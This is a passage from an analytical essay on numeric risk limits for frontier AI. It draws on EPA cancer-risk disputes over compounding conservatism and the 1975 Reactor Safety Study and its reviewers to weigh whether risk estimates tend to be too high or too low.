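The advantage also depends on the limit staying fixed. Ziosi and colleagues report that many AI developers judge a new model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline. The baseline may be the company's own previous model or a competitor's, and both keep changing. If each model may be 10 percent riskier than the one before, ten successive models can pass with accurate estimates while the total risk rises to 2.6 times its starting level. Koessler and colleagues' summary includes an example limit that is open to the same drift, under which the likelihood that cybercriminals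 use an AI system to cause a given amount of damage must not "increase by more than Y percentage points". Such a rule has to fix the baseline as well as Y.

Fixing a limit early also helps little if the company that has to meet it chooses the number. The surveyed experts disagreed more strongly with the statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds than with any other (−1.43). Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define risk limits.

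### Using risk limits to set capability limits

Koessler and colleagues propose a compromise. A company first states how much risk is too much. It then uses that limit, along with expert judgement and principles of safe design, to decide which capabilities would call for which safeguards. When deciding whether to train or release a model, it relies mainly on those capability thresholds. It can also consult a risk estimate directly, which is useful if a threshold is badly placed or out of date, but it doesn't base the decision on either the estimate or the threshold alone. They stop short of a strict rule mainly because nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably.

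Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a mass killing with a model's help, and analysts think that 20 people a year would attempt one. To stay within the limit, each attempt can have at most about a 1 in 200,000 chance of success, and the company has to work out how capable a model would have to be to exceed that. An analyst who assumes five attempts instead of 20 can allow each one a probability four times higher, and so permit a more capable model. Under the compromise, analysts can therefore still change the result by changing their assumptions. But the calculation happens before there is a finished model to approve, which weakens the temptation to do this and gives critics more time to question the figure of five.

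Koessler and colleagues had not revised the paper by late 2025. The closest thing to an update is *Risk Tiers*, a memo by Caputo and colleagues, including Schuett. They want numerical estimates wherever analysts can model the risk, which they think is possible for cyber-attacks, and descriptive scenarios where the margin of error would be too large. They expect that risk estimates may eventually "supplement or replace" tests of capability. Koessler and colleagues had already said that better estimates should play a more direct role, so Caputo and colleagues differ from them mostly in how confident they are.

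Companies have been slower to move, and business may be less keen on the idea than other sectors. In Schuett and colleagues' survey, business respondents were neutral on basing capability thresholds on risk limits (−0.08), while everyone else was mildly in favour (0.70). Business respondents may know better than others how poor the estimates are, but companies in their sector would have to publish those estimates.

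## The case that estimates overstate the risk

Some writers think that risk estimates are more often too high than too low, although critics and defenders of numeric limits both worry mainly about low estimates. Regulators tend to tell their analysts to err on the side of safety, and people who warn about a danger may gain money, attention or favourable rules by making it look large. If these writers are right, an analyst who lowers an estimate to meet a limit may be making the estimate more accurate.

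### How cautious inputs compound

A conservative assumption is an input chosen to overstate risk rather than understate it. When an analyst multiplies many such inputs, the overstatements multiply too, which is called compounding conservatism.

Suppose an analyst estimates the cancer risk from a polluted well by multiplying four quantities: the concentration of a chemical in the water, the amount a person drinks each day, the number of years the person drinks it, and the chance of cancer per unit of dose. The uncertainties in the four quantities are independent and lognormal, with the same standard deviation σ on the logarithmic scale. To be safe, the analyst sets each quantity at its 95th percentile, the value with only a 5 percent chance of being too low.

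On a logarithmic scale, multiplying becomes adding. The 95th percentile of a bell curve is 1.645 standard deviations above its middle, so n inputs together put the estimate n × 1.645σ above the median of the product. The uncertainty in the product grows more slowly. Variances of independent quantities add up, which gives the product a variance of nσ² and a standard deviation of σ√n. Dividing one by the other gives:

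distance above the median = (n × 1.645σ) ÷ (σ√n) = 1.645 × √n standard deviations

Suppose an analyst estimates a risk by multiplying the 95th percentiles of n independent lognormal inputs, each with a log standard deviation of σ. With four inputs, the logarithm of the estimate is 3.29 standard deviations above its mean, which puts the estimate at the 99.95th percentile. The analyst wanted a 1 in 20 chance of underestimating the risk and ended up with a 1 in 2,000 chance. The estimate also exceeds the product's 95th percentile by a factor of e^(1.645σ(n − √n)), which is about 27 for four inputs when σ is 1.

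| Number of inputs, each at its 95th percentile | Percentile of the resulting estimate | Estimate divided by the product's own 95th percentile (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 1 |
| 2 | 99.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 99.95 | 27 |
| 6 | 99.997 | 340 |

Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, calls the effect "creeping safety". Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, applied the two measures in the table to simple products and five published analyses. Compounding was dramatic in some cases and much less in others. Compounding is weak when one input contains most of the uncertainty. If σ is 2 for one of the four inputs and 0.2 for the others, the estimate falls at the 98th percentile and is only 2.6 times too high. If the inputs all rise and fall together, there is no compounding.

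### The argument over cancer risks

American environmental regulators have argued since the 1980s about whether their estimates overstate risk. Nichols and Zeckhauser complained in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986) that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) hid its caution inside technical calculations. Analysts might assume that a factory always ran at full capacity, that somebody spent a whole lifetime outdoors at the most polluted spot, and that humans were as sensitive as the most sensitive animals tested. The officials who decided on rules usually saw only a "plausible upper bound", without the most likely figure or the range. Many knew this estimate was high, but few knew by how much. If a risk is the product of five factors and analysts double each one, the estimate is 32 times too high. For one dry-cleaning chemical, experts who tried two values for each of three factors got estimates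 that differed by a factor of 35,000.

Nichols and Zeckhauser accepted that officials might choose to be cautious, but wanted them to make that choice openly, after seeing an average of the possible risks weighted by likelihood. If a chemical has a 90 percent chance of posing a risk of 1 in 100,000 and a 10 percent chance of posing a risk of 1 in 10,000, the average is about 2 in 100,000, which is about a fifth of the cautious estimate but nearly twice the most likely one.

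The dispute was especially sharp over Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites, where a higher estimate can mean a more expensive clean-up. The EPA had already decided that, after a clean-up, no more than 5 to 10 percent of the people potentially exposed should face a cancer risk above its goal. Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, argued that the agency's instructions to analysts compounded so many cautious inputs that clean-ups had to go far beyond this. Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins (1997), in *Conservative versus Mean Risk Assessments*, measured the effect at 141 sites. The EPA's cautious values for contamination, length of exposure and the amount people swallow produced risks 27 times higher than average values did, the same effect as tripling each of the three. (The match with the 27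 in the table is a coincidence.) With average values, more than 40 percent of the sites that required a clean-up would have moved into the range where the agency could choose whether to require one.

This shows how much caution the agency added, but not how far its estimates were from the truth, because both sets of figures came from the same kind of model. Finkel had already replied in *Has risk assessment become too conservative* (1989) that the critics were counting only the errors that made estimates too high. Assessments commonly ignored indirect exposure, such as breathing in chemicals that evaporate from a hot shower, and assumed that everyone was equally susceptible to cancer, so an estimate with several cautious inputs could still be too low.

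Finkel also cited comparisons with actual cancers. For about two dozen substances, including cigarette smoke and vinyl chloride, scientists had reasonably good data on both humans and animals. One research group found that cautious extrapolation from animals agreed fairly well, on average, with the human data. This is better evidence than most in the dispute because it compares estimates with actual cancers rather than with other estimates. However, it tests only the step from dose to cancer, so the EPA could still have exaggerated the dose.

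Finkel also argues that whether an estimate is too high depends on what it is used for. In a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes, the average level of radon, a radioactive gas, was about 10 picocuries per litre, but only about one home in five had more than that. As a guess about a random home, 10 would be too high about four times out of five. It would still be the right figure for calculating total exposure, because a few homes have very high levels.

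The National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, which presents the view of some members of a committee that included Finkel, uses the same fact to answer the complaint about compounding. The mean of a lognormal quantity is e^(σ²/2) times its median, while its 95th percentile is e^(1.645σ) times its median. As the uncertainty grows, the mean catches up, and it overtakes the 95th percentile when σ passes 3.29. From then on, an analyst who sets every input at its 95th percentile underestimates the mean risk, and each extra input makes the underestimate worse. With four inputs, the results are:

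| σ of each input | Factor by which an input is typically off (one standard deviation) | Estimate divided by the mean risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 98 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 170 |
| 3 | 20 | 5.7 |
| 3.5 | 33 | 0.23 |

In every row, the true risk has only a 1 in 2,000 chance of exceeding the estimate. Even so, the estimate in the last row is less than a quarter of the mean.

The mathematics is correct, but it supports the EPA only where the uncertainty is enormous. With a σ of 3.29, an input could easily be 200 times higher or lower than its median. Estimates of how much water people drink are not that uncertain. The chance of cancer at very low doses may be, since Nichols and Zeckhauser report that the EPA's preferred type of model often gave risks hundreds or thousands of times higher than the alternatives. The cautious choice is therefore easier to defend for the step from dose to cancer than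 for the assumptions about factories and people that somebody could check.

### Reactor accidents

The nuclear industry has complained of exaggeration too. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which power companies fund, reviewed the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, some of whose inputs were deliberately cautious. EPRI and the Lewis Committee, an NRC-appointed panel, disagreed about whether the study's results were too high. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the 1975 study's mean was most likely 12 times too high, and that if the study was too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four. It also found that the study's error range was too narrow by a factor of 13. The 1975 analysts had apparently been far too sure of their numbers, so any claim to know that those numbers can't be much too low deserves caution. EPRI's funders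 also owned the reactors, so Madison's warning about judging one's own cause applies to them too.

The accident record doesn't support a correction that large for core damage. The highest figure in the study's range was 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. If that was 12 times too high, American reactors had about a 3 percent chance of at least one such accident in 3,840 reactor-years, yet one happened at Three Mile Island. The study may have overstated deaths more than core damage, since little radioactive material escaped in that accident.

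The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later re-examined what happens after a core is damaged, partly because it thought its earlier studies were too pessimistic. Its *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA) Report* (2012) modelled severe accidents at two plants, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania and Surry in Virginia, and compared them with an extreme scenario from a 1982 study. In that scenario, every safety system failed and the containment building gave way after an hour and a half. The reactor released 67 percent of its caesium, causing an estimated 92 early deaths at Peach Bottom. In most of the new scenarios, the reactors released between 0.5 and 2 percent of their caesium and iodine, generally many hours later, and the risk of early deaths was essentially zero.

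Part of the difference is a correction. Analysts used to think that if a blackout at a plant like Surry burst a tube in a steam generator, a large amount of radioactive material would escape early. The new model showed another pipe failing soon after the tube, inside the containment building, which would keep most of the material in. But another part comes from the choice of accidents. The NRC generally left out accidents that it expected less than once in a million reactor-years, or once in ten million if the containment failed early or the material bypassed it. It also relied on exercises and advice from the plants' staff instead of calculating how often operators would make mistakes. A study of the more likely accidents can't show that an earlier study exaggerated the worst one. The NRC advises caution about its estimates below 1 in 10 million per year, because events it did not study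 could matter more.

Lyman (2011), in *NRC Study Shows the Serious Consequences of a Fukushima-Type Accident*, criticized a 2010 draft of the study for the Union of Concerned Scientists. For people within 50 miles of Peach Bottom, the draft gave a 160 in a million chance of a fatal cancer after a rapid blackout accident, or about 880 deaths. That was only a third of the figure for the extreme release modeled in 1982. The draft also assumed that a fifth of the people living 10 to 20 miles away would leave promptly without an evacuation order. Lyman concluded that the NRC had essentially confirmed its old results. That goes too far because, as Lyman also points out, the draft did not model the 1982 accident. In the final report, the NRC acknowledges that the gap between the two studies shrinks over larger areas. The NRC had good evidence that early deaths are less likely than once thought,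 but much weaker evidence about cancer in the wider population.

The cancer figures also depend heavily on how the analyst treats small doses. The main results assume that even the smallest dose carries some risk. Ignoring yearly doses below the natural background cuts the estimated cancer risk by a factor of about 3 for larger releases and 100 for smaller ones.

### Who gains from a high estimate of AI risk

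People who suspect that warnings about AI are exaggerated mostly blame the interests of those who give them. In the Axios article *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) describe a plan by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that includes mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". He thinks large companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, but that these costs would be unworkable for the many small custom models that businesses use.

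That gives large companies a motive to support strict rules, but it doesn't show that they inflated any estimate. A rule can hurt small competitors and still address a real danger. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those anyone can download and modify. They add that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, which is a modest sign that it believes its own warnings.

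AI companies also gain from low estimates when they want to release a product. A company could exaggerate the danger of AI in general while playing down the danger of its own model. A numeric limit would apply to that model, so the exaggeration would not make the model's risk estimate more cautious.

Outside the companies, research groups and campaigners may attract more donations and attention if the danger looks large. Some motives are not financial. *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk*, a personal essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, admits that believing in the catastrophe was tempting because working to prevent it promised to give life "objective significance". The essay adds that people usually state probabilities as percentages, so a tiny probability looks absurd when written down, and they choose a larger one.

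The philosopher David Thorstad has made the broadest case for exaggeration in a blog series called "Exaggerating the risks". According to his *Blog update*, he argues there that many claims about existential risks, such as human extinction, are inflated. He begins with climate change, which scientists have studied closely enough for outsiders to check alarming claims. If people who worry about extinction overstated a risk that others could check, their figures for AI deserve less trust, although this wouldn't show how far off those figures are.

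Ben Garfinkel observes in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that people who study existential risks tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. Someone who first hears of a possible threat to humanity might reasonably give it a 10 percent chance of being real. Further study can lower that figure for an asteroid, but for AI there may be little to study, so the first guess may stand. Similarly, Nichols and Zeckhauser noticed that regulators were most likely to overestimate the cancer risks that were most uncertain. The pattern Garfinkel describes doesn't prove a bias, however, since a new and powerful technology could be both unusually dangerous and unusually hard to analyse.

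### Estimates of extinction

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median forecaster with a strong record on other questions gave 0.38 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think that even the lower figure may be a vast overestimate. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Months of argument during the tournament changed few minds, so participants' initial opinions probably shaped the results.

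They also show that a forecaster's record can't reveal this kind of error. Two forecasters could both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two disagree about only one event in a hundred, by less than a percentage point. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that one was better. A forecaster could therefore overstate the probability of rare disasters ten-thousandfold and still have an excellent record.

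Another of their arguments is weaker. The same scoring rule heavily penalizes a forecaster for giving a tiny probability to something that then happens, so Narayanan and Kapoor say that an unsure forecaster should report the high end of the plausible range. But they concede in a note that the rule actually rewards reporting the mean. If a forecaster thinks 1 in 100 and 1 in a million are equally likely to be right, the mean is about 1 in 200. That is much higher than the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, which is 1 in 10,000, but it isn't inflated. Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted regulators to use the mean.

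Narayanan and Kapoor say little about why forecasters might underestimate the risk. They argue that the burden of justifying estimates falls on people who want to restrict AI development, not on their opponents. A numeric limit would shift that burden to developers, who would have to show that the risk was low enough. Their evidence is much stronger for the claim that nobody knows the probability of extinction than for the claim that the usual figures are too high. They also say that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk, even though they consider that risk too uncertain to estimate.

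Some people reply that forecasters have been too little concerned about AI. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. Forecasters with strong general records were further off than AI experts. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that such forecasters deserve more trust about AI risk than AI experts do.

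Todd's result doesn't settle the probability of catastrophe, which depends on whether very powerful AI arrives and how likely a catastrophe is if it does. Suppose a forecaster had put the first probability at 50 percent and the second at 1 percent, for a total of 0.5 percent. Learning that powerful AI is certain to arrive would only double the total. The second probability depends on whether people can control such systems and how they use them, and a record of predicting test scores or revenue is weak evidence of either. Faster progress could raise the second probability by leaving less time to develop safeguards.

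### Why opposite biases rarely cancel

Biases that raise estimates and biases that lower them roughly cancel out only if they are similar in size, and nobody knows their sizes. If cautious inputs raise an estimate by a factor of 3 to 30, and missing scenarios lower it by a factor in the same range, the result could be anywhere from ten times too low to ten times too high.

Even if the errors balanced on average, they would still distort comparisons between risks. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine two chemicals, one twice as dangerous as the other. If analysts overstate the risk of the more dangerous chemical by a factor of two and that of the safer one by a factor of ten, the safer one looks two and a half times as dangerous as the other. Something like this nearly happened in 1985, when the EPA decided to reduce the lead in petrol, which it thought might prevent 5,000 deaths a year. Critics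 objected that petrol with less lead might contain more benzene, which causes cancer. The EPA had calculated the benzene risk by extrapolating from workers who had breathed more than a thousand times as much, but had counted lead deaths only among white men aged 40 to 59. The rule survived partly because even the inflated benzene estimate was small.

A numeric limit makes the biases even less likely to cancel, because an owner whose estimate exceeds the limit looks mainly for overly cautious inputs to correct, as the Tennessee Valley Authority had reason to do at Watts Bar. Suppose an estimate exceeds the limit and is correct only by luck, because cautious inputs raise it tenfold and missing scenarios lower it tenfold. If the owner replaces only the cautious inputs, better data support every change, but the final estimate is ten times too low.

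According to Finkel, by 1989 every official cancer estimate that the EPA had proposed to revise had come down, generally by a factor of about ten. The agency lowered its figure for methylene chloride, a solvent used to decaffeinate coffee, by a factor of nine. Government researchers who analysed the full uncertainty found that if the EPA wanted to keep a 95th-percentile estimate, it might well have raised the figure by half instead. The National Academies appendix argues that scientists had put much more money and effort into testing whether chemicals were safer than the EPA assumed than into testing whether they were more dangerous, for instance in combination.

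Owners who mostly revise their estimates downwards may only be removing excessive caution, which complicates using such revisions to test whether numeric limits distort estimates. A cluster of estimates just below the limit is better evidence of distortion, because owners who were only correcting excessive caution would end up at varying distances from the limit.

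## The 1975 Reactor Safety Study and its reviewers

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated American nuclear power, paid for the Reactor Safety Study, hoping it would reassure the public. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to the new NRC, which published the final study in October 1975. The analysts developed their method as they went, which left them many modelling choices, and their sponsor had made its wishes clear. If a sponsor's wishes tend to lower risk estimates, the effect should be visible in this study.

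### Numbers the AEC could not use

Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated in 1957 that the worst accident at a power reactor could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. The AEC wanted to add how unlikely this was, but it had only a poll of experts, from which it took a figure of around one in a million per reactor-year. Some experts had refused to give a number at all, according to Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, because answering would have implied that somebody could work one out. (WASH-1400 was the document number of the Reactor Safety Study.)

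In 1964 the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC asked for an update, and one member expected newer safety systems to improve the result. But reactors had grown larger, and the estimated worst case rose to perhaps 45,000 deaths. Wellock (2021) recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that the AEC again looked for probabilities to present alongside the death estimates. One contractor, using the little operating experience available, could say only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 reactor-years. With 1,000 reactors, that limit would have allowed two major accidents a year. A second estimate, which combined judgement with failure data and diagrams of the safety systems, ranged from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 quadrillion. The two results were compatible, since the first was only an upper limit, but together they left the probability uncertain by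 a factor of 20 trillion. The AEC's regulatory staff judged them useless, and the agency did not publish the update.

A few years later the staff had to deal with another tiny probability, General Electric's estimate of how often its reactors would fail to scram. A scram is an emergency shutdown in which control rods move into the core and stop the chain reaction. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, estimated that scrams failed about once in a thousand attempts. A plant typically had one disturbance a year that required a scram, such as a loss of feedwater, so a country with 1,000 reactors could expect one failed scram a year. General Electric put the odds of failure at 2.4 in 10^15, or about one in 400 trillion, and all four reactor manufacturers argued that such an accident was not credible. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called General Electric's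 figure "nonsense" and told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities". Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put the probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

General Electric's figure was about 400 billion times lower than Epler's. Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards can easily produce a difference that large. If five safeguards each fail independently once in a thousand attempts, all five will fail together once in 10^15 attempts. Epler had allowed for common-cause failures, such as a manufacturing defect that had disabled the scram relays at a West German reactor. If a defect of that kind stops all five safeguards once in 10,000 attempts, the chance that they fail together is about 1 in 10,000, however many safeguards the analyst multiplies. Hanauer's phrase suggests gaming, and the manufacturers had a motive, since they would not have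 to design against an accident that was not credible. But an engineer who sincerely overlooked common causes could have reached a similar number.

The dispute also led the AEC's staff to write down an informal goal that a major accident should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, and any one type of accident, such as a failed scram, less than once in 10 million. Like the NRC's later goal, it was too strict to check against experience.

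### A study meant to reassure

In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked for the unpublished update. The AEC refused, but promised him a new study. Over the next two years the AEC lost a court case about its environmental reviews, and the Environmental Protection Agency pressed it to justify leaving the worst accidents out of them. In March 1972 Hanauer met Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whom the AEC then hired to lead the study. Rasmussen warned that the result would lack precision. Hanauer had wondered whether the AEC dared to attempt the study "till we really know how".

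Wellock draws on a notebook in which Tom Murley, an AEC employee who helped Rasmussen find staff, recorded what the agency's leaders said about the study. The general manager, R. E. Hollingsworth, thought the study would bury the 1957 report. The chairman, James Schlesinger, was optimistic that it would show existing designs to be grossly conservative. James Ramey, an influential commissioner and passionate supporter of nuclear power, was afraid of another embarrassment and did not want Rasmussen to calculate deaths until he had convincing probabilities. "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it," he said. Ramey also added a section, later the executive summary, that compared nuclear accidents with everyday dangers such as cars and aeroplanes.

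Rasmussen, the study's lead analyst, won Ramey over in May 1973 with a rough estimate that a core melt with serious effects on health would happen once in a million reactor-years. He had done little fault-tree work by then, so the figure was mostly judgement. In September, about a year before his team produced a draft, he publicly told Congress that he expected the report to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power, which was what his listeners wanted to hear.

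### Worse than one in a million

The August 1974 draft put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 17,000 per reactor-year, about 60 times higher than one in a million. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Rasmussen's 1973 estimate covered only melts that seriously harmed people's health. But the AEC's leaders had expected him to confirm the old belief that the chance of any kind of meltdown was one in a million. The team also found that most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, and less from the sudden rupture of a large pipe, which regulators had concentrated on.

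Analysts who were fitting their answer to the AEC's hopes would probably not have reported a core melt every 17,000 reactor-years. This estimate is the best evidence in the episode against a simple story of bias, but it would be stronger evidence if a high melt frequency had hurt the AEC more. The team also concluded that most melts would harm few people, so the AEC could still say that reactors were safer than cars or dams. The informal goal of one in a million applied to major accidents, so the reported melt frequency would not necessarily breach it if most melts were not major accidents. Anyone who wanted a reassuring answer therefore had more reason to push down the estimates of deaths than the frequency of melts.

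The first reviewers found errors in roughly that pattern. The regulatory staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (1974) thought the draft's core melt frequency was "substantially higher than reality", partly because the team treated every part as either working or failing completely, although a pipe is much more likely to crack than to break in two. But the staff also called some of the accident consequence calculations optimistic, and complained that the team had dismissed severe earthquakes too quickly and had used medians instead of means, which lowered the probabilities by about a factor of two. On balance they agreed that the risk was very low. Because they worked for the agency that wanted this conclusion, their opinion that the melt frequency was too high deserves less weight than their list of optimistic errors, which went against their employer's interest.

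### The square-root model

Critics attacked the final version so fiercely that in 1977 Representative Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee holding hearings on it, asked for an independent group to write a new summary. The NRC instead appointed seven experts, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the whole study. The group included critics of the study, defenders, and people who had not been involved. It reported its findings in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978).

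The most notorious calculation the reviewers examined was the method Rasmussen's team used for common-cause failures, which the team called the square-root bounding model. The team could not calculate the frequency of such failures directly, so it made one model meant to be too optimistic and another meant to be too pessimistic, and took a value between their results. It used this method, for example, to estimate the chance that three adjacent control rods would all fail to enter the core. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts.

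In the optimistic model the rods fail independently, so the probability is (10^-4)^3, or 10^-12. In the pessimistic model, whenever one rod fails there is a 1 percent chance that all of them do, so the probability is 10^-2 × 10^-4, or 10^-6. The team multiplied the two bounds and took the square root, which gives their geometric mean:

√(10^-12 × 10^-6) = 10^-9, or one in a billion

The ordinary average of the same two bounds is about 5 × 10^-7, or one in two million, which is 500 times the team's answer. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind".

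The team used the square root because it assumed that the true value followed a lognormal curve and that the two bounds lay equally far from the curve's median on a log scale, which makes their geometric mean the median. But a lognormal curve this wide has a mean far above its median. If the bounds are the 5th and 95th percentiles, the logarithm of the probability has a standard deviation of ln(10^6) ÷ (2 × 1.645), or 4.2, and the mean is e^(4.2²/2), or about 6,800 times the median.

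| How the analyst combines the two bounds | Chance that all three rods fail |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean, as in the study | 1 in 1 billion |
| Ordinary average | 1 in 2 million |
| Mean of the lognormal curve | 1 in 150,000 |

The last figure is higher than the pessimistic bound, which suggests that the curve was a poor choice. The geometric mean also gives an absurdly low bound as much influence as a sensible high one. If six rods had to fail instead of three, the optimistic bound would drop to 10^-24 and the pessimistic one would stay at 10^-6. The geometric mean would then be 10^-15, close to General Electric's figure, while the ordinary average would not change.

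Lewis and colleagues preferred a later estimate by the NRC's staff, which was based on actual failures. The only scram failure in 659 reactor-years was at the West German reactor, which gives a rate of about 1.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. With monthly tests, a failed system would go unnoticed for two weeks on average, so the chance that it is broken when needed is 0.0015 × 2/52, or about 6 in 100,000. This estimate is rough because it rests on one failure, although workers had found and fixed a similar defect at an American plant before it opened. The staff's estimate is four to five times the study's estimate for the whole scram system. The square-root model therefore seems to have distorted the final result much less than the 500-fold gap suggests.

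Lewis and colleagues also explained that this calculation caused more anger than equally important ones because it was mathematically well defined, so critics could prove it wrong. Arguments over engineering judgement tended to end with each side saying the other was mistaken. This is good evidence that numbers make errors easier to catch.

### Errors in both directions

Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the study's core melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study's error bounds were in general "greatly understated". The study gave the core melt figure a margin of a factor of five in each direction. They thought this margin was too small but did not have time to work out a better one.

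Too narrow an error margin can also make the risk look smaller. For a lognormal curve with a median of 1 in 17,000, if the 5th and 95th percentiles are each a factor of five from the median, the mean is 1.6 times the median, or about 1 in 10,500. If they are really a factor of 20 away, the mean is 5.2 times the median, or about 1 in 3,200. A regulator who judged plants by the mean would see the risk roughly triple with no change in the median.

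The March 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama shows why the group couldn't say whether the study's estimate was too high or too low. The fire disabled many safety systems that were supposed to be independent of each other, and the operators saved the reactor by improvising. Rasmussen's team had not treated fire as an important cause of accidents, which lowered its estimate, but it had also given operators no credit for improvising, which raised it.

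The team made a different kind of mistake when it analysed the fire in an appendix. Four relief valves had failed after five and a half hours, and the team estimated how likely they were to have failed earlier, when the reactor was hotter. It assumed that the time to failure followed an exponential curve with an average of five and a half hours, which gives a 63 percent chance of an earlier failure. An exponential curve always gives a 63 percent chance of failure before the average time, whatever that average is, so the figure contained no information about the valves. They had failed because their shared supply of compressed air ran out. Lewis and colleagues noted that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has about a one in seven chance of going 500 on the next.

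For other mistakes, it was easier to tell whether they raised or lowered the estimated risk. The team had grouped accidents by the amount of radioactive material they would release, and then added to each group 10 percent of the probability of its neighbours. This raised the estimated risk slightly. Lewis and colleagues called it "plain wrong" and remarked that there would have been an outcry if it had lowered the risk. If they were right, the study's critics were also searching harder for errors that made the risk look too low.

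In the other direction, the team reasoned that an earthquake would have to disable at least two safety systems to melt the core, but forgot to allow for the number of possible pairs, which is 45 for ten systems. The team also assumed that radiation adds a fixed number of cancers to a population, rather than a percentage of the cancers people would get anyway. The percentage model would have raised the estimated cancers by a factor of 1.5 to 4, and the group could not say which model was right.

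The team studied only two reactors but applied the results to 98 others. The boiling water reactor it chose had an automatic device that stopped the recirculation pumps, which cut the calculated chance of a core melt after a failed scram by a factor of ten. Many other boiling water reactors had no such device in 1975.

In *Sensitivity Analysis of the Reactor Safety Study*, Parkinson, Rasmussen and Hinkle (1979) varied the inputs for both reactors, which indicates how much errors like these could change the total. Even when they cut the failure probability of a system, or of a whole class of parts, to a hundredth of its value, the risk to the public fell by less than half. Two electricity companies paid for this work, and Rasmussen was checking his own study, but the finding follows from the arithmetic of adding up many sequences. An analyst who wants a much lower total therefore usually has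 to change several inputs or leave something out.

By the same arithmetic, underestimating a system's failure probability can distort the total risk far more than overestimating it. If a system accounts for a tenth of the estimated risk, correcting a hundredfold overestimate lowers the total by only about 10 percent, while correcting a hundredfold underestimate multiplies it by about 11. Parkinson and colleagues therefore saw more benefit in checking that the most sensitive systems were as reliable as the study assumed than in adding equipment to existing plants.

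### What outsiders could check

Lewis and colleagues had great difficulty checking the Reactor Safety Study's estimates, although defenders of numeric estimates say that outsiders can check them. The report was nearly a foot thick, with eleven appendices and no index. When members of the group tried to trace how the team had treated particular subjects, they went from the main report to one appendix after another without finding an answer. Many of the people competent to review the study worked for the reactor industry, where Lewis and colleagues thought there were "surely some inhibitions".

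When reviewers found mistakes, the team often responded badly. One company's reviewer counted 45 deficiencies in the draft and judged that most of them remained in the final version. When some critics asked about radioactive water seeping into rivers, the team replied that even in a fairly small river, the level of strontium would be "well below" the legal maximum. Lewis and colleagues repeated the calculation with the team's own numbers and got ten times the maximum. To defend its fault trees, the team showed 50 cases in which the predicted failure rate was within a factor of four of the real one. These cases involved simple devices such as meters and switches, whose failure rate depends on a single part that engineers already understand, so they gave no evidence about whether the method worked for a whole reactor.

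The group criticized the executive summary most harshly, and it was the only part that most people read. Its graphs compared deaths from reactor accidents with deaths from plane crashes, fires and hurricanes, but the reactor figures included only deaths soon after the accident, not later deaths from cancer. Reviewers had repeatedly asked the team to label these "early fatalities", but it kept the word "fatalities". The summary also gave readers little idea of how uncertain the probabilities were. It is the clearest sign of the sponsor's influence, because it came from Ramey and was more reassuring than the calculations behind it.

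The group rejected a charge of dishonesty based on memos by a member of Rasmussen's team. It strongly supported the study's method, calling fault trees and event trees sound, and wanted the NRC to use them more widely wherever there were enough data. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that these methods could ever give much confidence that core melts were far rarer than experience had already shown.

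### The 1979 statement and Three Mile Island

The commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then had to decide what to do with the numbers. The agency's *Briefing on Use of WASH-1400 by NRC Staff* (1978) records a dispute over what the review meant. Bunch, a staff member, explained that colleagues could not agree on what the review group had said, and that some seemed to have read their own views into it. Commissioner John Ahearne thought Lewis had told them that the uncertainties were too large to use the figures even to compare risks. Yet Lewis and colleagues had written that the study was most successful at providing a logical framework and showing the relative probabilities of different accidents.

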